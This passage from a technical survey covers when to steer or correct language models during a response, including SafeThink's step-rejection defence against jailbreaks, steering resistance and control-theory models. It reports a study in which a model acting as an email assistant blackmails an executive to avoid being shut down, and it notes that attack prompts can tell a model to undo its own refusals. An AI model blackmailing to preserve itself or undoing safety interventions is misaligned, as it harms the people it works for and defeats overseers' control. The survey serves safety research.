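With ω = 0.1 and k = 1, for example, the strength falls to half its initial value after 10 steps and a tenth after 90, regardless of the response's length. The method also rescales each steered activation to its original norm, so steering changes only the activation's direction.

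### How strong the push can be

A steering strength that works at one position can ruin the text when applied at many. Gao and colleagues compared four options in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, with responses of up to 32 tokens. For each option, they looked for the smallest strength that corrupted most outputs. They call this the maximum steering factor, but usable strengths are lower. The last column is a calculation for a hypothetical 40-token prompt and a full 32-token response.

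| Where they steered | Gemma-2B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma's strength added up over all steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 | 1,600 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 | 216 |

As the last column shows, the models tolerated far more steering on the response than on the prompt, so the total dose alone does not determine when the text breaks down. This is probably because steering all the prompt tokens damages the stored request, which the model uses to generate every later token, while steering the response leaves that request intact.

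The short responses probably helped too. Repeated pushes build up over a response, so a strength that doesn't break Gemma over 32 tokens may be too high over 1,000. The operator has to reset the strength after changing where steering is applied or how long it lasts. For example, a strength of 20 is well below Gemma's failure point when only the last prompt token is steered, but four times its failure point when all prompt tokens are steered.

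Taimeskhanov and colleagues help explain why too much steering corrupts text instead of just strengthening the behaviour. In their simplified model, steering changes the probability of each token z as follows:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(α M(z))

M(z) measures how much more likely token z is after text that shows the target behaviour than after text that does not. When α is large enough, the token with the highest M becomes the most likely, even if it fits the sentence poorly. Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 20% and M = 1, "refuse" has 0.1% and M = 2, and "Sure" has 79.9% and M = −1. At α = 2, "Sorry" rises to about 90%, which is what the operator wants. At α = 8, "Sorry" falls to about 6% and "refuse" rises to 94%, although "refuse" makes no sense as a first word.

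Experiments on eleven language models showed the same rise and fall in the probabilities of individual tokens. The theory also predicts that, for small α, the model's average prediction error grows in proportion to α², so halving a small α should cut the added error to about a quarter. To choose a strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the text clearly degenerates, then searching lower strengths for the one that has the greatest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

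### What remains after steering stops

The effect of a single push lasted through about 80 tokens of reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, but only one word when Mistral was pushed toward Italian. This difference is consistent with the text route, since "Let" suggests that an explanation will follow, while "Due" can begin a sentence in either English or Italian. The words a push produces are therefore more useful than its strength for predicting how long the effect will last.

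Belitsky and colleagues edit the key–value cache once to try to make the effect last without depending on a particular word. Ordinary steering can amplify itself, because each new token is steered directly and also attends to the altered cache entries of earlier steered tokens. The researchers argue that a single edit avoids this build-up and makes the result less sensitive to the exact settings.

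*Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes a similar method that edits only the values. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key, and the paper reports that adding vectors to rotated keys destroys the information the keys hold. Belitsky and colleagues do edit keys, so the problem may depend on how the vectors are built and where they are added. Neither method adds computation to later decoding steps.

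An edited entry stays in the cache, but its influence can fade as the text grows. Suppose it receives 5% of the attention in a 50-token context. If the model writes 950 more tokens, and each attracts as much attention as the average unedited token, the edited entry's share falls to about 0.3%. Some attention heads keep attending strongly to particular early tokens, and the effect would last longer if the edited entry belongs to one of them. The operator can measure how long the effect lasts by tracking the behaviour at increasing distances from the edit.

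### Steering diffusion language models

In diffusion language models, an intervention is timed by denoising step, not by token position. Shnaidman and colleagues found that steering had the most influence in the earliest steps. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measures when an attribute develops by dividing the steps into blocks and calculating how much of the total growth in the attribute's features occurs in each. It also compares the gain from steering at each step with the resulting change in the model's probabilities. The operator still has to choose which positions to steer within each step. *DLM-Scope* (2026) steers either all positions or only those where the feature is most active, and steering only some positions can still affect the whole response because attention runs in both directions. *TRACESTEER* (2026) builds a new steering vector at each step from the model's previous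 tentative answer. According to *Subliminal Clocks* (2026), these models also carry an internal signal of how far denoising has progressed, and experimenters can steer that signal.

### Which behaviours need one push and which need continued pressure

Steering a single token is enough when it changes a word that determines how the rest of the response goes. The decision to reason before answering works this way in several models. The prefilling results suggest that refusal does too in many chat models, although prefilling inserts the words directly and so doesn't test whether steering one token can produce them. The operator should steer the last prompt token if the first word of the response decides the outcome, or the token just before the deciding word if that word comes later. For a behaviour that depends on how the model interprets the request, steering the whole prompt weakly is better.

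Steering needs to last slightly longer to change the language of a response. Mistral did not stay in Italian after one ambiguous word, but it needed little further steering after a few complete words. Steering for a short window, or with a strength that falls quickly, fits this pattern. The same approach may suit a refusal whose first word, such as "Sorry", can also introduce an answer.

Continued steering suits features that the model can abandon at any sentence, especially if the prompt encourages the opposite. Informal style is one example, since a single intervention was not enough for it in Mistral. Avoiding insults throughout a long response is probably another, because the model could be polite in the first paragraph and still insult someone in the tenth. Constant steering is the simplest option, but its strength has to be low enough for the longest response the operator expects.

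Steering the same behaviour can require different timing in different models. Of the reasoning models that Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 often settled on a refusal early, so steering at the start has a reasonable chance of having a lasting effect. GPT-OSS-20B decided gradually, so an operator would do better to test steering that continues through the reasoning.

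## Intervening in mid-response: redirection and recovery

An operator can't always intervene at the start of a response. A harmful aim may become clear only once the model has begun to reason about the request, and a response that opens safely can still go wrong later. The operator then has to redirect the response while the text already written continues to influence what the model writes next. Even if the redirection works, the model may later return to its earlier course.

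### Rejecting an unsafe step and inserting a correction

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, tried to redirect reasoning models that accept images as well as text. Training such models to reason better can make them less safe. R1-Onevision, for example, gave in to 69.07% of the attacks in a collection called Hades, compared with 19.13% for the model it was built from. The team's method, SafeThink, checks each reasoning step before it becomes part of the response:

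1. The model proposes the next step.
2. A separate safety model scores the reasoning up to and including that step, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the software keeps the step.
4. If the score is below 0, the software discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model write a replacement, sampling three candidates.
5. The model continues its reasoning from there.

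The insertion is a short prefill in the middle of the response, so it works through the text route, as re-inserted header tokens do.

The simpler method of discarding the unsafe step and trying again failed. In three models, even the best of 20 alternative steps scored below the threshold. Once the phrase was in place, two samples were enough. A hypothetical example shows why. If a safe step has a 1% probability, 20 attempts will include at least one only 18% of the time. If the phrase raises that probability to 60%, two attempts will include at least one 84% of the time.

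To find the phrase, the researchers showed GPT-4 examples of unsafe reasoning and asked it for corrections of one to five tokens. They compared how often each correction led to a safe next step and how much it changed the model's probabilities. "Wait, think again" left the scores below the threshold, so interrupting the model without mentioning safety was not enough. The examples came from the same four attack collections that they later used to test SafeThink, so the phrase may work less well against new attacks.

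In LlamaV-o1, SafeThink reduced the success rate of attacks from the JailbreakV-28K collection from 63.33% to 5.74%. In R1-Onevision, it reduced the rate on Hades from 69.07% to 5.65%. The test was strict because the team counted an attack as successful if any of three sampled responses contained harmful content. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell only from 65.20% to 65.00% in one model. The next table compares SafeThink with other defences, averaged across models.

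| Defence | Successful attacks | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| No reasoning before the answer | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| Very brief reasoning | 31.78% | 52.98% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start of the reasoning | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

The fixed sentence, "Let's think about safety first", comes before the first reasoning step, earlier than any SafeThink correction, yet it prevented far fewer attacks. Acting early therefore can't fully explain SafeThink's success. SafeThink also discards unsafe steps, checks the later ones and uses a different phrase, and the comparison doesn't separate these factors.

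SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that took about seven to nine seconds. Raising its main setting, the threshold, from 0 to 0.3 improved safety only slightly, but it lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista from 65.0% to 61.4% because SafeThink interrupted harmless reasoning more often.

One correction may not be enough. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to hide malicious code in a harmless-looking file. After the first insertion of "Wait, think safely", the model suggests that the image might be a metaphor for embedding the code. It declines only after a second insertion.

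### How much of the benefit comes from the first steps

To find out how long SafeThink has to stay active, Ghosal and colleagues let it intervene only in the first m reasoning steps, where m is the "steering depth". They tested three models, each on a different attack collection. In all three, the share of successful attacks fell steeply over the first few values of m and had levelled off by m = 3, often by m = 2. They conclude that the early steps set the intent and plan of the reasoning, and that the later steps tend to stay safe once the early ones are.

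They also use the limit on m to explain why the method does little damage. If Dₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the inserted phrase causes at step t, the divergence over the whole response is at most

D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ

Later steps add nothing to the sum, because the unmodified model generates them. With m = 3 and a divergence of 0.5 at each step, the total is 1.5 however long the response runs. This limits how unusual the response can be for the original model, but a small early change can still have a large effect on the later text, and redirection depends on that effect.

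The experiment shows that early intervention is sufficient in these models, but not that it is better than late intervention, because the team never tested the same number of interventions at later steps alone. Increasing m from 3 to 10 adds seven later opportunities to intervene but keeps the first three. If the first three have already made the reasoning safe, the later checks have nothing to correct, so the curve flattens even if those checks would have worked on their own.

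A fair comparison would allow three interventions in steps 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and include only responses still running at step 7. It would also score the reasoning and the answer separately. Ghosal and colleagues counted an attack as successful if either contained harmful content, so a correction at step 7 counts as a failure if step 4 was harmful, even if the model goes on to refuse. An operator who hides the reasoning from users may care more about the answer.

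### Which sentences change the outcome

Counting steps is a crude way to time an intervention, because the third step may contain the plan in one response and a restatement of the question in another. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that matter most in the responses of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

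For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote that sentence afresh. Some of the new sentences meant the same as the original, so the team kept only those with a clearly different meaning. The importance of sentence S is then

KL(answers when the model writes something different, answers when it writes S)

By this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan and those that expressed doubt or went back over earlier work. Calculations mattered less, though they seemed to matter most under an older method that stops the reasoning after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. Under that method, a calculation scores highly because it produces a number, even if an earlier plan made the calculation almost inevitable.

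One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer falls steadily between sentences 6 and 12. Sentence 13 introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

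Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, again mostly plans, doubts and checks. This fits the resampling results, though the correlation between a sentence's attention score and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22. Attention also depends partly on a sentence's position in the response, so an operator shouldn't use attention alone to decide where to intervene.

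Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove the idea it expresses. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. In some responses, the model blackmails the executive. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and resampled from that point. If the same idea reappeared, they resampled again from where it did, and they counted the rounds needed before it stopped reappearing.

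Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Plans came back more persistently, and removing them for good had a larger effect. A monitor that reacted only to statements about survival would therefore act on sentences that barely affect the model's choice. The result comes from one scenario. It also concerns only what the models wrote, so it doesn't rule out an internal drive that never appears in the text.

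### Corrections written by hand and corrections the model writes itself

Macar and colleagues then inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, such as doubts, ethical concerns or suggestions to pause. They wrote some by hand and took others from a different model or from the same model in another context. They also sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning, so that the inserted sentence was one the model could plausibly have written there itself.

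The first three kinds hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion to see whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The table omits the cases where the model acknowledged the sentence.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
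|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten and resampled sentences changed the immediate plan about equally often but had very different effects on the final decision. A change of plan in the next sentence is therefore a poor sign that a correction has taken hold. Some of the new plans were also no better than the old ones. For example, after the handwritten sentence "is this really the right approach?", the model once dropped one way of stopping the executive and began to consider exposing the affair.

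Resampled sentences may work better partly because they are more specific. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. In one example, the model was considering whether someone else might have the executive's passcode, and the resampled sentence described that idea as speculative. In mathematics, however, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

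An operator can't always rely on resampling, because under attack the model may almost never write a safe sentence by itself. SafeThink combines the two approaches. It inserts a fixed, somewhat unnatural phrase, but the model writes the next step in its own words, and the safety model checks that step before the software keeps it.

### When the answer is settled before the reasoning ends

A correction is less likely to work if the model has already settled on an answer, and the text may not show that it has. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's answer partway through its reasoning. They trained a probe on the model's activations, forced the model to answer immediately, and asked a second model whether the text so far pointed to an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one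 mostly about general knowledge and the other about graduate-level science.

On the general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the final answer from the start, long before the second model could find it in the text. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times, while the probe was more than 90% confident of the final answer throughout. On the science questions, the probe and the second model improved at similar rates in DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was working out the answer as it wrote. In GPT-OSS, the difference between easy and hard questions was smaller.

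Changes of mind in the text were usually genuine. When the probe was at least 90% confident throughout a response, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of its steps, compared with 4.5% in other responses. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between these remarks and changes in the probe's confidence; either could come first. An operator who intervenes only once the model writes "wait" may therefore miss the moment when its answer changes.

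These findings concern multiple-choice answers, not refusals. The probe, like an outcome curve, shows only what happens if nobody intervenes. To find out whether confident answers are harder to change, the operator would have to insert the same correction at points of high and low confidence and compare the results.

Some outcomes build up over many sentences instead of being settled at one point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model progressively longer portions of that reasoning, and let it finish. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences. Correcting one sentence would leave many other slightly biased ones in place, so this kind of influence may require repeated correction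 or restarting the response.

### Disturbing the reasoning early, midway and late

Several studies from 2026 disturb a chain of thought at different points and measure whether the model recovers. The largest, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), tested nine open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved correctly. The researchers cut each chain of thought at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length and disturbed it in one of seven ways. The disturbances included random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact and a wrong reasoning step. Each model then continued eight times from its own disturbed reasoning.

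The models usually recovered, and larger models did so more reliably. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones. Expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", helped the models return to the correct solution. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its meaning, the models expressed doubt less often and their accuracy fell. Recovering from noise or false statements sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long.

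These results do not establish that early text always matters more, because a disturbance at 10% follows little correct reasoning, while one at 90% follows a nearly complete and correct solution that may already state the answer. The tests also used only problems the models had solved before, which makes recovery more likely than it would be on problems at the limit of their ability.

In a complementary experiment that starts from wrong reasoning, *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gives models between 10% and 90% of a failed solution and samples 32 continuations from each point. Accuracy falls as the supplied part gets longer. So a late error does little damage to a mostly correct solution, and a model is less likely to recover when its solution has been wrong for a long time. In both cases, the continuation tends to follow the existing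 text. For a safety intervention, this suggests that delay is a problem mainly when the text written in the meantime is harmful.

Comparisons between early and late positions can also mislead because the problems differ. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports what happens after an altered reasoning step, depending on where it occurs:

| Position of the altered step | Bypassed | Corrected | Error carried into the answer |
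|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Middle | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Late | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, task difficulty matters more than an error's position once the number of remaining steps is similar. Errors appear to matter less the later they occur, but this steady decline disappeared among responses with three or four steps remaining, where the error rates were 29.4% for early positions, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. Responses with a late error and few steps remaining tended to come from harder tasks, on which errors spread more often anyway. An operator comparing early and late interventions should therefore test both on the same requests.

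A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model noticed the error, because it may have ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again from the prompt. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that inserts an error into the reasoning, then hides the prompt so that the model has to answer from the faulty reasoning alone. If the model still answers correctly, it must have recovered from the error. A similar safety test could hide the original request after a correction to find out whether the corrected reasoning alone leads to a refusal.

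The best kind of correction may also depend on when the mistake occurs. *AndroidFlux* (2026) compares two remedies for mistakes by models that operate a phone. Rewinding returns the phone to its state before the mistake and lets the model try again. Injection leaves the mistake in place but supplies one correct next action. Over 312 episodes, rewinding improved success by 8.76 percentage points after early mistakes and 3.41 after late ones. Injection barely helped after early mistakes but added 5.86 points after late ones. The paper's explanation is that after a long history, the model needs a specific action more than another chance to think.

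SafeThink combines both approaches by rewinding one step and injecting a phrase. The results for phones suggest that a general reminder might be enough early in a response, while a late correction may need to spell out what to do next, for example by beginning the refusal. Nobody has tested this for refusals. Rewinding also can't take back text that a user has already read.

### When the model resists steering

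A model's ability to recover from disturbances is useful against accidents and attacks, but it becomes a problem when the disturbance is the operator's own safety intervention. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can return to its original task while steering is still pushing it away. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

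Researchers asked five models to explain everyday tasks such as adding fractions or organising a closet. They used a sparse-autoencoder feature to steer the model toward an unrelated topic at every generated token. They set the strength of each feature so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored the text before and after them.

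In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering still had some influence.

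Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered responses. This rate of recovery was below 1% in the four smaller Llama and Gemma models. Without steering, the judge found no restarts in 7,892 responses pooled across models. Steering vectors made from Wikipedia articles produced recovery at a similar rate, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

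These rates count only explicit restarts, so they leave out responses that drift back to the topic without comment. They also depend on steering strength, with recovery most common slightly below the usual setting. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and much stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

With an instruction in the prompt to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of responses, up from 7.4%, and successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model attempted to recover more often, but the success rate per attempt hardly changed. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also increased attempts without raising their success rate.

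### Does the model react to the text or to its internal state?

The model might restart in response to its own off-topic text or to the disturbance in its activations. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and had the unsteered model continue from them. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the response. On the same prompts with steering active throughout, the model restarted only 2–3% of the time and improved about half the time.

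The off-topic words are therefore enough to trigger a restart, without any ability to sense steering. Continued steering makes the new attempt worse. It may also make a restart less likely, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers had to leave out prompts on which the steered model corrected itself early in order to get long off-topic openings.

Some evidence suggests that internal activity also contributes to recovery. The researchers identified 26 features that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Switching them off during steering reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off similar random features did not. Across 146 recoveries, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary responses. They may only be part of how the model processes off-topic text, so these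 results don't establish that the model monitors its own activations.

A second test concerned what happens after the restart. Once the model has written a few sentences on the topic, those sentences alone might keep it there. The researchers took 447 recoveries and scored the text under three conditions, with steering active during the scored text in each:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
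| Steered from the start | 8.7 |
| Steered after an ordinary on-topic opening of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

An ordinary on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own restart raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the restart, since "wait, that's not right" tells the model to disregard what came before. It could also come from internal mechanisms that become active when the model corrects itself.

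Some of the difference may also come from how the researchers chose the episodes. They define a recovery as a restart that improved the response, so the third condition contains only successes, while the other two contain new responses not selected for success. Researchers could remove this advantage by supplying the exact words of each restart to a new steered run and scoring what follows. This would also show how much of the resistance the words can produce without the original cache.

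### Checking again after an early success

In these experiments, recovery meant returning to the user's question. If an operator steers a model away from a harmful request, that request is still in the prompt, and returning to it would mean answering it. Self-correction could therefore undo protective steering as well as harmful disturbances. McKenzie and colleagues raise this risk but do not test steering for safety.

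Steering a model towards refusal might provoke less resistance than the researchers' results suggest. They left out abstract features, including one for politely rejecting a request, because models have difficulty recognising such steering as abnormal. A refusal is also a sensible response to a harmful request, whereas a description of body positions is an obvious mistake in an explanation of probability. But an attack prompt can instruct the model to correct itself whenever it starts to refuse, much as the researchers instructed it to return to the topic.

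Even rare reversals add up over a long response. Suppose that after a successful correction, the model has a 1% chance of returning to the harmful course at each reasoning step. About 3% of responses will have done so after 3 steps, and about 26% after 30 steps. An operator who tested only the first few steps after the correction would miss most of these failures.

For this reason, the operator should let test responses run to the end, using the same system prompt that real users will get. A harmless-looking instruction to stay on task could make the model more likely to abandon a protective intervention. After deployment, monitoring should continue even once the first correction has worked, although each further check could raise a false alarm. Restart phrases such as "wait" are natural places for an extra check, since the response may change course there in either direction. Regular checks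 are still necessary, because a model can also change its answer without such a phrase.

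## What control theory says about the best time to intervene

One push at the start was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B reason before answering, but a push at the last prompt token came too early to change the tense of "It is snowing." Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft and chemical plants, can explain both results. It has formulas for how much a push at each moment changes the result and for which results pushes can achieve at all. Engineers developed these formulas for much simpler systems than language models, so an operator can use them to decide what to measure but shouldn't expect them to give the best time to intervene.

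### States, inputs and sensitivity

The state of a system is everything about its present that affects its future. For a language model, that is the text so far, plus the key–value cache if an intervention has altered it. An input is whatever the operator adds at a given step, such as a steering vector or a supplied token. An outcome is reachable if some series of inputs leads to it from the current state. A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other. Reachability depends on when the inputs begin. For example, a response with no harmful content is reachable before the model writes its first word, but not after it has written three paragraphs of harmful instructions.

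In the simplest mathematical model, the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜuₜ

Here xₜ is a list of numbers describing the state, and uₜ is the input. The matrix Aₜ determines how the state carries over to the next step, and the matrix Bₜ determines how the input affects the next state.

Suppose the process ends at step N, and the operator judges it by a weighted sum of the final state, c · x_N, such as how strongly the finished text refuses. A push at step t enters the state as Bₜuₜ, and every later step multiplies it by that step's matrix. By the end, it has changed the outcome by

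c · (A_{N−1} ⋯ Aₜ₊₂Aₜ₊₁Bₜuₜ)

An engineer can calculate the effect of a push at every step t in one backward pass. The pass starts with λ_N = c and applies λₜ = Aₜᵀλₜ₊₁ at each earlier step, where ᵀ means swapping the matrix's rows and columns. The effect of a push at step t is then λₜ₊₁ · Bₜuₜ. Engineers call λ the adjoint, and λₜ is the sensitivity of the outcome to the state at step t. If the state at every step counts, with weights cₜ, the rule becomes λₜ = cₜ + Aₜᵀλₜ₊₁.

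The adjoint shows how much a push at step t matters for one chosen outcome. To find out what all the pushes together can reach, and at what cost, engineers use the controllability Gramian:

W = Σₜ MₜBₜBₜᵀMₜᵀ, with Mₜ = A_{N−1} ⋯ Aₜ₊₁

*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) explains the Gramian as a measure of how much energy from the inputs can reach each part of the state. If W is zero in some direction, no series of pushes can move the final state that way. If W has an inverse, the cheapest way to move the final state by d, counting cost as the sum of the squared pushes, is

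uₜ = BₜᵀMₜᵀW⁻¹d, at a total cost of dᵀW⁻¹d

The effects of these pushes add up to WW⁻¹d = d, as required. Each push is proportional to the sensitivity at its step, so the least-effort schedule has the largest pushes at the steps where a push has the most effect.

### A worked example over 20 steps

Let the state be a single number s, such as the formality of the writing:

sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + guₜ

The number φ is the share of s that carries over to the next step, and g is the immediate effect on s of a push of size 1. One such push at step k of 20 adds g to s. Each of the remaining 20 − k steps multiplies that effect by φ, so gφ^(20−k) is left at the end.

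| Step of the push | φ = 0.9, effect at the end | φ = 0.9, sum over all steps | φ = 1.1, effect at the end | φ = 1.1, sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135g | 8.8g | 6.1g | 57g |
| 10 | 0.35g | 6.9g | 2.6g | 19g |
| 20 | g | g | g | g |

With φ = 0.9, the effect of a push fades over time, so the last step is the best time to push if only the end matters. With φ = 1.1, the effect grows, so the first step is best. If every token counts, the first step is best even at φ = 0.9, because an early push affects all 20 steps as it fades, while a push at the last step affects only one. The best time therefore depends on whether the effect grows or fades in the model, and on which part of the response matters to the operator. For example, an operator who cares only about a response's closing advice can intervene late, but one who wants no insults anywhere has to intervene early.

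The best time to intervene also depends on whether the operator wants to minimise the total dose or the sum of the squared pushes. With φ = 0.9 and g = 1, a single push of size 1 at the last step moves the final state by 1, and both measures equal 1. Spreading the pushes over several steps, in proportion to how sensitive the final state is to each, produces the same shift and lowers the sum of squares to 0.19, but raises the total dose to 1.7. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict from theory that the error from weak steering grows with the square of its strength, which favours spreading if errors at different tokens simply add up.

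φ probably varies during a real response. Suppose it is 0.9 at every step except just after step 10, where it is 10. A push at step 1 leaves 1.5g at the end, a push at step 10 leaves 3.9g, and a push at step 11 leaves only 0.39g. The best time to push is just before the sensitive step, and one step later most of the benefit is gone. Steering the tense of "It is snowing" during the response followed this pattern, working just before the verb but not one token earlier or later.

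### Why a short stretch can decide the outcome

The scalar example assumes a sensitive step without explaining why one would exist. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) explains such steps without a linear model. It treats a model's possible responses as a mixture of groups and examines how much of the end of a response one can remove before the model's rewritten ending puts the response in a different group.

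For the lock-picking prompt, the narrow group might be instructions in a numbered list, the broad group all instructions, and the remaining responses refusals. An experimenter draws a response from the narrow group, cuts the last r tokens, and lets the model write a new ending. If r is small, the response usually remains a numbered list. If r is larger, the cut may remove the list format but leave the opening "Sure", so the new response still gives instructions, but not necessarily in a list. If the experimenter cuts the whole response, the model may refuse.

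The theorem compares groups of cut responses by total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups have identical probabilities and 1 when they have no text in common. It requires two conditions at the chosen r, for some small ε:

1. Cut responses from the narrow and broad groups are at most ε apart.
2. Cut responses from the broad group and the rest are at least 1 − ε² apart.

The rewritten responses are then close to an ordinary sample from the broad group, with a total variation distance of at most

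ε × (1 + max(1, R)/√2)

where R is the probability of the rest divided by the probability of the broad group. A critical window is the range of r over which the result changes from the broad group to the narrow one. Because r counts from the end of the text, a large r corresponds to an early position.

The proof compares both groups with a third experiment, which cuts and rewrites texts from the broad group in the same way. By the first condition, the cut texts from the narrow and broad groups are nearly alike. The model continues both by the same procedure, which can't make them more different, so their difference adds at most the first ε. A text from the broad group can end up outside that group after rewriting only if its remaining opening could also have begun a text outside it. By the second condition this is rare, and the second term follows from the small overlap by Bayes' rule.

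The theorem makes few assumptions. Cutting more text must only remove information, as truncation always does, and the same model must write the new ending with the same settings. Li and Chen (2024) proved a similar result for diffusion models in *Critical windows*, but only for mixtures of groups whose probabilities each have a single, well-behaved peak. The 2025 theorem drops that requirement, but it doesn't guarantee that a window exists, because there may be no r that satisfies both conditions.

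The factor R matters for safety because harmful responses may be rare. If 1% of responses are harmful and the rest are refusals, R is 99 and the bound is about 71ε. To keep the bound below 0.1, the harmful and safe openings can overlap by only about two parts in a million. Bayes' rule shows why the limit is so strict. If an opening is 20 times as common in harmful responses as in safe ones, it raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 20:99, which is still only a 17% chance. It takes more evidence in the text to settle a rare outcome, so the window for intervening tends to close later.

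### Refusals and random walks

Li and colleagues apply the theorem to refusals by assuming that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. The two modes have the same probabilities up to some position, then become almost completely different over the next k tokens. If safe responses always open with some form of refusal, the window is the first k tokens. The same framework covers an Anthropic demonstration in which Claude switched from coding to looking at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. The window there came partway through, when Claude first went to look for the pictures.

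This example assumes the sharp separation that it would ideally explain. It is mainly useful for showing what recovery training changes. Recovery examples give the safe mode some of the same openings as the harmful mode, so a harmful opening no longer identifies the harmful mode, and the model can still change course. Li and colleagues say this is why Qi and colleagues' training succeeded.

In the second example, a model works on a mathematics problem in steps of +1 or −1. The probability that a step is +1 is 0.5 + Δ in the model's strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in its weak mode. The model solves the problem if it reaches +A and fails if it reaches −A. There is no single deciding word. Each step is weak evidence about the mode, so the window stays open until the evidence has built up.

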